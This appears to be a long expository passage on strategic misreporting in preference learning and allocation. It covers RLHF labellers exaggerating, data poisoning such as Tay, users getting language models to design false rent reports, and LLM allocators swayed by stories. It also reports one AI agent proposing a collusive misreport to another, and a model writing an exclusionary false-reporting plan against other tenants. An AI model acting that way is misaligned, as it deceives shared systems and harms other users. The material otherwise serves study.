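In the computing mechanism of Dehghan and colleagues, owners put a number on each job. People often can't do that for what they want from a shared system, so designers also train systems on what people do, or on which of two options they choose. Dishonesty is rarely a problem with a single user. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the usual model, called an assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is and the assistant must infer it from their behaviour. Someone who misleads the assistant gets worse help, so they have good reason to teach it accurately.

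Fickinger and colleagues extended this model to a system that acts for several people, and called the extended model a multi-principal assistance game. The system tries to maximise the total benefit to everyone, while each person cares about their own benefit. Because the system's goal no longer matches each person's, a person may gain by teaching it something false about what they want.

Learning from several people is harder than learning from one, even if they are all honest. Suppose a robot can do one of three tasks, which are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. If each person demonstrates their favourite, neither demonstrates the second task, which has the highest total value (0.8). In an earlier version of the work, Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot can copy one consistent demonstrator without loss, but with several it may keep choosing the wrong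 task however long they demonstrate.

### Demonstrations as votes

Demonstrations can work like ballots when several people each show a robot a sequence of actions and a learning method turns these sequences into the robot's behaviour. Gibbard's 1978 theorem therefore applies to any such learning method. It implies that a strategy-proof method must be a lottery over rules, each of which either lets one person control the result or allows only two results.

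One common family of methods is especially easy to exploit. These methods describe behaviour by its features, such as the number of hours spent on each task, and look for a goal that would explain the demonstrations. With $N$ demonstrators, the robot ends up matching their average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tau_R)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\tau_i)$$

Here $\phi(\tau_i)$ is the list of features in person $i$'s demonstration and $\phi(\tau_R)$ is the same list for the robot. Someone who wants the robot's features to be $\phi_i^*$ can solve this equation for their own demonstration:

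$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j)$$

The best exaggeration is therefore $N$ times the person's own ideal, minus the sum of what everyone else demonstrates. If no possible demonstration has those features, the person chooses the closest one.

### Three laboratories and one robot

Suppose three laboratories share a robot, and each demonstrates how many hours of a ten-hour shift the robot should spend cleaning. The robot follows the average. Lab A wants 3 hours, lab B wants 4 and lab C wants 8, so if all three are honest, the robot cleans for 5 hours. If the other two are honest, lab B can get the 4 hours it wants by demonstrating 3 × 4 − (3 + 8) = 1 hour. Lab C would need to demonstrate 3 × 8 − (3 + 4) = 17 hours, which is longer than the shift, so it demonstrates 10.

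| Hours demonstrated (A, B, C) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 8 (all honest) | 5 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 8 (B exaggerates) | 4 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 10 (C exaggerates) | 5.7 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 10 (all exaggerate under the average) | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, no lab can improve its result under the average. A wants less cleaning but can't demonstrate less than none, C wants more but can't demonstrate more than ten hours, and B has what it wants. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved the general case in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*. When reports are averaged and people with different ideals each want the result as close as possible to their own, all but at most one of them report an extreme in equilibrium. Anyone who doesn't report an extreme gets exactly the result they want. People can reach such an equilibrium without knowing each other's aims, by taking turns adjusting their own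 reports to the others' latest ones.

The final average in this example happens to equal the median of the true ideals. But if the labs had wanted 1, 2 and 8 hours, they would have demonstrated 0, 0 and 10, and the robot would have cleaned for 3.3 hours, although two of the three labs wanted 2 hours or less. Exaggeration also destroys information, because a designer who receives 0, 2 and 10 can't tell whether lab A wanted three hours of cleaning or none.

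If the robot uses the median instead, B gets its 4 hours by being honest, and neither A nor C can move the result closer to its own ideal. But if each lab's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal, the total loss with honest reports is higher under the median (17) than under the average (14). Li and colleagues give this as one reason organisations still average paper reviews and teaching evaluations. Some also want unusual opinions to count, or find averages easier to explain than more elaborate median rules.

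The median also ignores who is best informed. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation company that refines a language model using workers' reports about traffic. Because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate worker, its losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. Their method adjusts each worker's weight after road sensors show who was right, which makes honest reporting the best strategy and limits the growth in losses to about $\sqrt{T}$. An allocator could use the same method for forecasts of how long a job will run, but not for reports of how much a lab wants clean equipment, because no sensor can check them.

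### Is exaggeration too hard to compute?

With many features, people might find it too difficult to work out the best false demonstration, but Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can find it quickly by solving a standard least-squares problem. They tested this on a small grid with three kinds of square. In the earlier version, the second of two people valued the first two kinds at 0.9 and 1. This person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other valued only the first kind, but by taking a route they wouldn't otherwise have taken when the other valued only the third, so the incentive to exaggerate depends on how much people disagree.

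The calculation assumes that the manipulator knows the learning method and everyone else's demonstrations. Real users would have to guess these, but crude exaggeration can still work. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter messages. Within 24 hours, users had trained it to make racist comments, partly by sending extreme messages and partly by sending many of them.

### Demonstrations with real consequences

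So far, a false demonstration has cost the demonstrator nothing. But suppose the demonstration is also the lab's real cleaning for the day. If lab B wants four hours of cleaning but demonstrates one, it has to work with dirty equipment. Fickinger and colleagues include this cost by having each person maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}[R_i(\tau_R)]$$

where $R_i(\tau_i)$ is the direct benefit of the person's own demonstration, $R_i(\tau_R)$ is the benefit of what the robot does later, and $\beta$ is the weight of the first relative to the second.

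When people make a single choice between options whose values are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, demonstrating honestly is the best strategy under every learning method if $\beta > M$. A false demonstration gives up at least 1 in direct benefit, which is multiplied by $\beta$, and can gain at most $M$ from the robot. For longer tasks, $M$ has to be the most that a whole run can be worth, rather than a single step. If values don't have to be whole numbers, the condition becomes $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. With $M = 10$ and a gap of 0.1, $\beta$ would have to exceed 100.

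A smaller $\beta$ still helps. Suppose three voters choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. A voter has a reason to lie only when the other two vote for different options, neither of them the voter's favourite. An honest vote then creates a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to the voter on average, while a vote for the voter's second choice makes that option win.

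| Voter's values | Honest, β = 0 | Lie, β = 0 | Honest, β = 1 | Lie, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

When votes have no direct consequences, any voter whose second choice is worth more than 1/3 can gain by lying. One third of all possible sets of values meet this condition. When $\beta$ is 1, twice the value of the second choice must exceed the value of the first plus 1/3, and only one ninth meet that condition. These are fractions of possible preferences, so they don't measure how often real voters would lie, which also depends on how the others vote.

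The weight $\beta$ depends largely on how long people demonstrate compared with how long the robot works afterwards. If a lab demonstrates for 20 days and the robot then works for 200, $\beta$ is about 0.1, too small for the guarantee. In the grid experiment, the manipulator became honest only when $\beta$ was above 100. The remedy is therefore better suited to systems that keep learning from people's ordinary work than to systems trained in a short session. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have avoided its problem by learning from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

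Honest demonstrations still reveal only people's favourites, so the robot may miss a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting each person choose repeatedly, with the robot carrying out an option only the first time that person picks it. Impatient people then go through the options from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking.

### One labeller among many

Developers of language models more often use comparisons than demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers choose the better of two outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they would prefer. The usual statistical model assumes that the chance of choosing output $a$ over output $b$ rises with the difference in their value to the labeller:

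$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

A labeller chooses $a$ about 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and about 95% of the time if it is 3. The developer can therefore estimate the strength of a labeller's preference from how consistently they choose, so a labeller can exaggerate by choosing more consistently.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that also works for a shared cluster. Team 1 cares only about processors and team 2 only about memory. Policy $a$ gives the teams half of each resource, while policy $b$ gives them three-quarters of the processors and no memory. If both teams are honest, the total value is 1 for $a$ and 3/4 for $b$, so $a$ wins. If team 1 pretends to dislike memory as much as it likes processors, the reported total for $a$ falls to 1/2 and $b$ wins. Team 1 then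 gains 1/4 and team 2 loses 1/2.

The damage can be much worse. Suppose ten labellers value policy $a$ at 0.99 each. An eleventh values $a$ at 0 and policy $b$ at 0.01, and nobody else wants $b$. But $b$ has a lot of a feature that no one cares about, and the eleventh labeller claims to love that feature. If the method lets one person report a value as high as 10, $b$ wins by 10 to 9.9, and the true total value falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

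Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a leading method for combining different people's feedback can fail this badly even with unlimited data. The failure depends on honest labellers' preferences being far weaker than the strongest the method allows. A developer could limit it by letting each labeller exaggerate less, but this would also reduce the influence of people with strong preferences.

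### Why strategy-proof learning can lose so much

A developer could instead require a strategy-proof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no such method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit when there are $k$ labellers whose preferences are unrestricted.

Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others. All ten share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. Gibbard's theorem restricts a strategy-proof method to lotteries over two types of rule. A rule controlled by one labeller picks that labeller's favourite. A rule limited to two outcomes has to fix them in advance, and will probably leave out the shared second choice if many options could turn out to be it. The expected total is therefore about 1, roughly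 a tenth of the possible 9.9. More data wouldn't help, because the loss doesn't come from errors in estimating what people want.

If no outcome has a negative value for anyone, picking a labeller at random and following their preferences achieves the bound. Each labeller has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite outcome, which they value at least as much as the best compromise.

### The pessimistic median

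To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method first uses each labeller's choices to estimate how much that person values each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median value across labellers for each feature separately. Finally, it chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within the margins of error, so they call it pessimistic.

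With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that labeller $i$ can gain by lying is about

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the labeller's comparisons cover more of what the system might do. They have to cover bad policies as well as good ones, because a lie could lead the system to any of them. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

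The shortfall from the best possible average benefit has two parts. As the number of labellers $k$ grows, one part shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$ and the other grows like $k\sqrt{d/n}$. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The first part shrinks only if the median preference approaches the average one. That is a reasonable assumption when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not when they are skewed. If 60% of labellers value a feature at −1 and 40% value it at 10, the median is −1 and the average is 3.4, however many labellers there are. The system would then avoid a feature that people value highly on average.

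The method also assumes that the system can set each feature independently, which is rarely true when resources are limited. For example, a cluster might be able to run only one of two projects and choose the one with the higher median value.

| Labeller | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, Y wins with a total value of 11. If labeller 1 claims that Y is worth nothing, Y's median falls to 1 and X wins. Labeller 1 then gets 5 instead of 4, but the total falls to 10. If the cluster could run both projects, the lie would not change the outcome, because both medians would still be positive. A fixed budget therefore brings back the incentive to lie that the median was meant to remove.

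### When only the direction of a choice counts

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary pooled feedback can come close to being strategy-proof. They consider a model that chooses between two options at a time and is trained on questions that match the ones it will face in use. On average, the model benefits or harms people exactly as if it picked a random labeller for each question and followed that person's choice.

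If labellers always choose the option they prefer, each question becomes a vote. When seven out of ten labellers prefer option $a$, the equivalent lottery picks it 70% of the time. A labeller can misreport only by switching their vote to the other option, which makes the option they prefer less likely to be picked.

Honest labelling is no longer the best strategy when choices vary with the strength of preference, as in the usual statistical model. A labeller who would honestly choose $a$ 60% of the time can help $a$ by choosing it 90% or 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that more exaggeration is then always better. But a labeller who consistently chooses the option they slightly prefer is hardly lying, and if everyone does this, the method approaches the strategy-proof vote. The remaining gap between the two shrinks exponentially as choices become more consistent, so it matters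 most on questions where people are nearly indifferent.

This seems to conflict with *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which notes that pooled feedback can work like a Borda count and so reward misreporting. A Borda count can score options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose one labeller ranks three options $a, b, c$ and another ranks them $b, a, c$. Options $a$ and $b$ tie with three wins each. If the first labeller falsely chooses $c$ over $b$, then $b$ drops to two wins and $a$ wins.

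The difference is how the developer uses the feedback. If the developer picks a single winner from the scores, a false answer about $b$ and $c$ can help $a$. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, that answer only makes the system more likely to pick $c$ when choosing between $b$ and $c$, which the first labeller doesn't want.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can also lead to bad choices. Suppose nine people prefer $a$ to $b$ by 1 each, and one person prefers $b$ to $a$ by 20. Choosing $b$ over $a$ raises the total by 11, but the vote picks $b$ only 10% of the time, while a coin toss would pick it 50% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure benefit relative to a coin toss, so it can be negative. They proved that rules based on drawing a person at random have no guaranteed minimum share of the best result.

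They also compared methods using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, language-model answers and moral dilemmas. The strategy-proof lottery lost only a limited part of the possible benefit in all four cases. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered, not about which option was better. They treated the recorded choices as honest, so the comparison measures how much benefit is lost by using a strategy-proof rule but not the harm from manipulation.

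### Shared policies and individual shares

Most of these results concern a policy that everyone has to share. A school district chooses such a policy when it decides how much weight to give distance and siblings, as does a charity when it sets rules for distributing food. The results of Wojtowicz and colleagues apply directly to these decisions, at least when people judge the rules and not their own share. The results on demonstrations and on feedback from labellers can also apply if each option is a complete allocation, but applying them takes more care.

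The $1/k$ bound assumes that people might rank the options in any order, which isn't true of people who care only about their own share. A district could therefore find it hard to get families to say honestly what its priorities should be, but have no such difficulty when it uses deferred acceptance to assign places under those priorities.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* considers a grid operator that needs households to change their electricity use by a fixed total amount and wants to share out the changes at the lowest total discomfort. Households can't easily put a price on a cold room, so the operator asks each one to compare pairs of possible changes and estimates its discomfort from the answers. The operator then calculates the allocation and pays each household according to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. The rule still discourages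 lying with estimated discomfort because the operator estimates each household's discomfort only from that household's own answers.

The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons it answers. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, a household that overstated its costs could gain up to $0.22 when the operator paid households their estimated costs. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, the largest gain from any of the four misreports tested was $0.03. Unlike the median method, this method works when the total is fixed.

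Few households would answer 1,000 questions, but an operator that allocates repeatedly can spread them over time. It pays a fixed amount for each comparison, whatever the answer, and asks less often as its estimates improve. The operator must be able to afford the payments and must know how consistently each household chooses. If it doesn't know this, it will take careless answers as a sign that a household hardly minds a cold room, and will give that household too large a share of the cuts.

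## Users who get help from language models

Manipulating a complicated allocation rule used to take expertise or a lot of time. JPMorgan had professional traders, and parents in the west of Boston had a group that studied how the city assigned school places. Some designers have relied on most users having neither. Spliddit, a website that thousands of people a year use to divide rent, inheritances and credit for joint work, uses a rule for rent that is not strategy-proof. Its developers assumed that manipulation would matter little in practice because users don't know in detail how the algorithm works (Verma and Unnikrishnan, 2025, *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*).

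A language model can now explain such a rule in plain words, suggest false reports, and fill in the form. This weakens the assumption, but how much this matters depends on whether the false reports benefit the people who submit them.

### When a false report lowers the rent

Each tenant tells Spliddit what every room is worth to them, in amounts that add up to the total rent. The site assigns the rooms to maximize the total value that tenants reported for the rooms they get. It then sets the rents so that no tenant would rather have another tenant's room at that tenant's rent. If several sets of rents qualify, it picks the one that is best for the tenant who gains least.

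Suppose X and Y share a flat that costs $10. X values room 1 at $8 and room 2 at $2, while Y values them at $4 and $6. The table shows what X gets if Y is honest.

| X's claim for rooms 1 and 2 | X's room and rent | True value minus rent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 (honest) | room 1, $6.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 and 5 | room 1, $4.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 and 7 | room 2, $6.50 | −4.50 |

X keeps room 1 with any claim above 4, and the rent falls as the claim gets closer to 4. With a claim below 4, X gets the wrong room and a high rent. A language model can explain this to X in a minute, but it can't find the best claim without a good idea of what Y will report. Old friends may know that about each other, but strangers moving in together probably don't.

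### Four schemes for five tenants

Verma and Unnikrishnan studied a flat with five rooms, five tenants and a total rent of $36. They tested four schemes for false reporting on Spliddit's public demonstration page. For one scheme, they used a single request to ask Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, to explain the algorithm to someone who knew little about it and to say how tenants A, B and C could keep D and E out of the three best rooms. The model replied with specific numbers for the three to report.

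The study compares the schemes by who gets which room and at what rent, but a tenant who pays less for a much worse room hasn't gained anything. The next table therefore shows what each room is worth to its tenant minus the rent, using the honest reports as the tenants' true values.

| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
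| "Exclusionary": A, B and C against D and E | 0.80 | −0.20 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| D and E exaggerate in response | 1.40 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| The others secretly subsidise E | 1.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| "Cost minimization": D and E together | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 | 2.00 |

In the exclusionary scheme, A, B and C each claim that a different one of the best rooms is worth 15 to them. They get those rooms, which was the goal in the request to Claude, but each pays $9.20 and none of them benefits. Compared with being honest, A gains nothing, B loses 1 and C loses 2. D and E, the supposed victims, move to worse rooms, but their rents fall by exactly enough to make up for it. B and C would now both prefer E's room at E's rent.

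D and E do worse if they respond by exaggerating too. They recover the rooms they would have had under honest reporting, but each pays $9.60, which is more than E's room is worth. Only A does better than under honest reporting, losing the best room but getting a cheap one.

In the cost-minimisation scheme, D and E claim to be almost indifferent between the rooms. Their rents fall from $9.20 and $8.20 to $7 each, which Verma and Unnikrishnan count as a saving. But D gives up a room worth 10 for one worth 6, and E gives up a room worth 9 for one worth 4. The three honest tenants each gain 1.20 at D and E's expense.

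Only the secret subsidy clearly helps the person it is meant to help. E gains $2.20 compared with honest reporting, but the other four lose $7.20 between them, mostly because C and D end up in rooms they don't want. They could have given E the same benefit by reporting honestly and giving E $2.20 in cash.

The study therefore shows that someone with no technical knowledge can easily get a coordinated set of false reports, but not that the people who submit them profit. Profitable lies exist under Spliddit's rule, as the example with two tenants shows, and a tenant who asked for the largest gain might get better advice. A current model could write a short program that tries thousands of false reports and compares the results using the tenant's true values.

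*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how language models vote. It works out the result of every ballot a model could cast and judges each result by the preferences the model was given. It can therefore distinguish lies that improve the result for the model from lies that don't, and count attempts to manipulate a vote when no lie would help.

Verma and Unnikrishnan also worry that these tools will mostly help people who already have advantages. A group scheme needs allies who trust each other, and a newcomer to a city may have none. A language model can suggest numbers for a user and two allies to report, but it can't make the allies stick to the plan.

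### Models that submit rankings for people

People can also let a model make the decision for them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) studied markets in which language models ranked jobs, high schools or nurseries for applicants. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places. They paired each of three market descriptions with each of five sets of preferences, and ran 100 trials of each pairing for each model and rule.

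They compared five rules: immediate acceptance, deferred acceptance, top trading cycles, letting applicants choose in random order, and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. The last of these removes applications that displace somebody without helping the applicant who made them. In the earlier example of students who could benefit from swapping priorities, the adjusted rule deletes student 3's fruitless application to school A and runs the process again. Students 1 and 2 then get their favourite schools, and student 3 still gets C. The adjusted rule is not strategy-proof, although lies that help the applicant are hard to find.

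| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants | Truthful rankings by models | Truthful rankings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Choosing in random order | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The human figures in the first two rows come from a 2024 experiment led by Claudia Cerrone. Hoshino and colleagues reused its instructions, and these rows cover only the preferences that match that experiment. The third row's comparison is less exact because the instructions differed.

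People were more honest under the adjusted rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though only the ordinary rule guarantees that honesty is best. The models' answers were more honest under the ordinary rule, as the theory predicts. Their written reasoning sometimes included the rule's name and best strategy, which were not in the instructions and presumably came from published work on matching. If a district publicly explains why honesty is safe, its explanation may therefore also influence the advice that models later give its families.

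The theory predicted the models' behavior less reliably under top trading cycles. Although this rule is strategy-proof, Gemini ranked truthfully only about 70% to 90% of the time in most settings, less often than under the adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful under top trading cycles than under the adjusted rule. The wording of the instructions also affected GPT-5.2, which was less truthful when they described a job market than when they described schools. A family that relies on one model therefore can't assume that another would submit the same list.

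Truthful reporting was much rarer under immediate acceptance. Applicants whose models misreported often got a place they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreports often left applicants worse off, even in markets where a well-chosen lie could have helped. Several models could misreport in the same trial, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one lie, and an applicant might have gained from somebody else's mistake. Still, the results suggest that the models could exploit a simple weakness more reliably than a complicated one.

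Hoshino and colleagues also let the models negotiate directly, without a central rule. In one version, the computer paired applicants and institutions at random for up to 30 rounds of messages. Negotiation produced a stable result, in which no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to the match they got, in at most 60% of trials in any setting. Deferred acceptance did so in at least 86%, so an allocator was still needed even when everyone had a capable model representing them.

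These markets were tiny. The researchers gave every model all the preferences and priorities because full information makes lying easiest, which made this a hard test for honesty. A real family's assistant would have to guess which schools will be popular, perhaps from past admissions data. Newer models have surpassed both models tested, and might find the lies that those two missed under the adjusted rule.

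### Stronger models and clearer rules

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared older and newer language models under rules that make honest reporting the best strategy. The main tests used four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, three bidders each valued an item at up to $49, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. All four models bid too little on average, by about $0.50 to $5.30. People in similar experiments usually bid too much.

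The models' written plans suggest why. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to leave a profit. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but not here. GPT-4o planned this about equally often whether winners paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, so it seems to have applied a familiar strategy without adapting it to the payment rule.

Under deferred acceptance, the older models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. One short explanation, that rejection by one school doesn't reduce the chance of getting into the next, cut this to 0.2%. Asking the models to trace the rounds, or to think about what others might do, made their decisions worse overall. This suggests that an allocator can help users' assistants most by stating plainly why it is safe to report preferences honestly.

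The newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were already close to truthful, so explanations could do little to make them more so. About 45% of their auction plans included a reason why an honest bid was safe, compared with 2.7% for the older models. Stronger models should therefore make strategy-proof rules work better than they do with unaided people, many of whom misreport for no benefit.

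A user's instructions can still make a model's rankings less accurate. When Zhu and colleagues told the older models to act as if they disliked risk, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 4.2% to about 19%. Under deferred acceptance, ranking options honestly is the best strategy however much an applicant dislikes risk, but a parent who tells an assistant to play safe could end up with a list that leaves out the child's favourite school.

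Models that represent different users may also try to coordinate. In a test from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), two agents shared tokens in proportion to the values they reported, and the stated penalty for lying was zero. Their true values were 1 and 80. The agent with the lower value proposed that both report 1, which would have raised its share from about 1% to 50%. The other replied that this "would be dishonest for me" and suggested reporting their true values, but also asked about agreeing on a higher number. The first agent then proposed that both report 10.

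The second agent had good reason to refuse, even without any rule against lying, because the deal would have cut its share from almost 99% to 50%. Two agents with similar interests could more easily find a deal that benefits both. The airport drivers who switched off their apps together had to know and trust each other, whereas software agents could propose such a deal to every other user within seconds.

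### The poisoned apple effect

A new language model can change an allocation even if nobody uses it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call this the "poisoned apple" effect. In their setup, Alice and Bob each choose a model to deal with the other on their behalf. Before they choose, a regulator sets the market's rules, such as whether the models may exchange written messages and how many rounds they have. The regulator predicts which models they would choose under each set of rules and picks the set with the best predicted result.

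Suppose the regulator cares about fairness and allows written messages. A company then releases a model that is extremely persuasive in writing. Alice would use it, and Bob would get a worse deal, so the regulator bans messages. Without messages, the new model has no advantage and both people use their old models. But Alice happens to bargain better than Bob under the new rules, so she gains from the new model's release even though neither of them uses it.

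Shapira and colleagues found this pattern in data from real language models. In one bargaining example, Alice and Bob could choose among four models, and the best rules gave them 0.49 and 0.50 of the amount at stake. The regulator scored fairness as

$$1 - 4(p - 0.5)^2$$

where $p$ is Alice's share in the agreed split. An even split scores 1. After the release of a fifth model, the old rules would have scored 0.976, equivalent to a split of about 58 to 42. Another set of rules scored 0.990, equivalent to about 55 to 45, so the regulator switched. Nobody used the fifth model under the new rules, but Alice's payoff rose to 0.52 and Bob's fell to 0.46.

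The regulator was right to change the rules. If it had kept the old ones, Alice would have used the new model and the result would have been even less fair. Bob loses because the model is available, and the regulator can only limit the damage.

To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues used records of 80,100 bargaining, trade and persuasion games between 13 models. They calculated what would happen if each possible new model were added to each possible set of existing models, which gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each type of game and each goal of the regulator. Many releases helped one person and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

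Letting the regulator ban models can make the problem more common. In bargaining, when a regulator that wanted fairness could ban one model as well as choose the rules, the share of such cases rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator looks for the best combination of rules and bans, so it might ban an older model instead of the new one and change the rules, which gives a release more ways to shift the result. The problem eventually became less common as the regulator gained the power to ban more models.

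No one has yet observed the effect in a real market. The 13 models are old, the newest dating from early 2025, and each game had only two players. The regulator in the games knew how every pair of models would perform under every set of rules, and it switched rules for even a tiny improvement. Real regulators know less and move more slowly. California's grid operator, for example, changed its rules only after JPMorgan had exploited them. The poisoned apple effect would matter most to an allocator that updates its rules automatically to prepare for what users' software might do.

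### Stories that sway a language-model allocator

A language model can also read applications and decide who gets what, so applicants can try to influence it through the way they write. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among small groups of people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. Lukk based the fictional requests on common features of about 1.3 million appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe.

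Some requests differed only in the stated cause of the problem. In one example about rent, the applicant had lost a job after months of weak sales, had quit hoping to find better work, or had been fired after missing shifts because of drinking. Another version added that the applicant had started treatment and been sober for over 30 days.

| Difference in the story | Average extra money |
|---|---|
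| Outside cause instead of the applicant's own choice | $469 |
| Applicant's own choice instead of a stigmatised cause | $691 |
| Stigmatised cause with a step towards recovery instead of without one | $795 |

The last figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from $355 to $1,234. All three are large compared with the effect of the applicant's name. When the requests differed in other ways too, so that the comparison was not obvious, the average gap between white applicants and those of other racial groups was $121.

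Lukk's study of bias did not test lying, but its results show how much an applicant could gain from a false story that nobody checks. Suppose two people who both need help with rent share the $10,000, and the model gives $469 more to the one who was laid off than to the one who quit. If the second also claims to have been laid off, the model receives the same information about both and gives each $5,000. The liar gains about $235 at the honest applicant's expense.

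More capable models may be easier to sway in this way. On Lukk's standardised measure, the stated cause had almost three times as strong an effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that considers the reasons for someone's need will respond more to true reasons as well as false ones. But Lukk questions whether an allocator should copy the human habit of giving less to people it blames for their problems.

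Language models can also help applicants write more persuasively. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals written by models worked better on people than those written by humans. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models tried to change other models' decisions, and the stronger persuaders, such as DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more successful. These were experiments, so they don't show how often applicants have swayed a real allocator.

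The persuasion in the 2025 experiments also didn't require deception, because a writer could gain by choosing which information to reveal. An applicant who quit a job after months of falling pay could mention the falling pay and leave out having quit. An audit that looked only for false statements would miss the omission, because every sentence would be true.

An allocator could reduce this advantage by asking everyone the same specific questions, checking the most important answers, and giving no weight to how well people write. In the rent example, it could ask how the job ended and request a letter from the employer. A fixed form may miss an unusual hardship that an applicant would have explained in a free-form letter, so the allocator would still need a way for people to report such hardships and for someone to check them.
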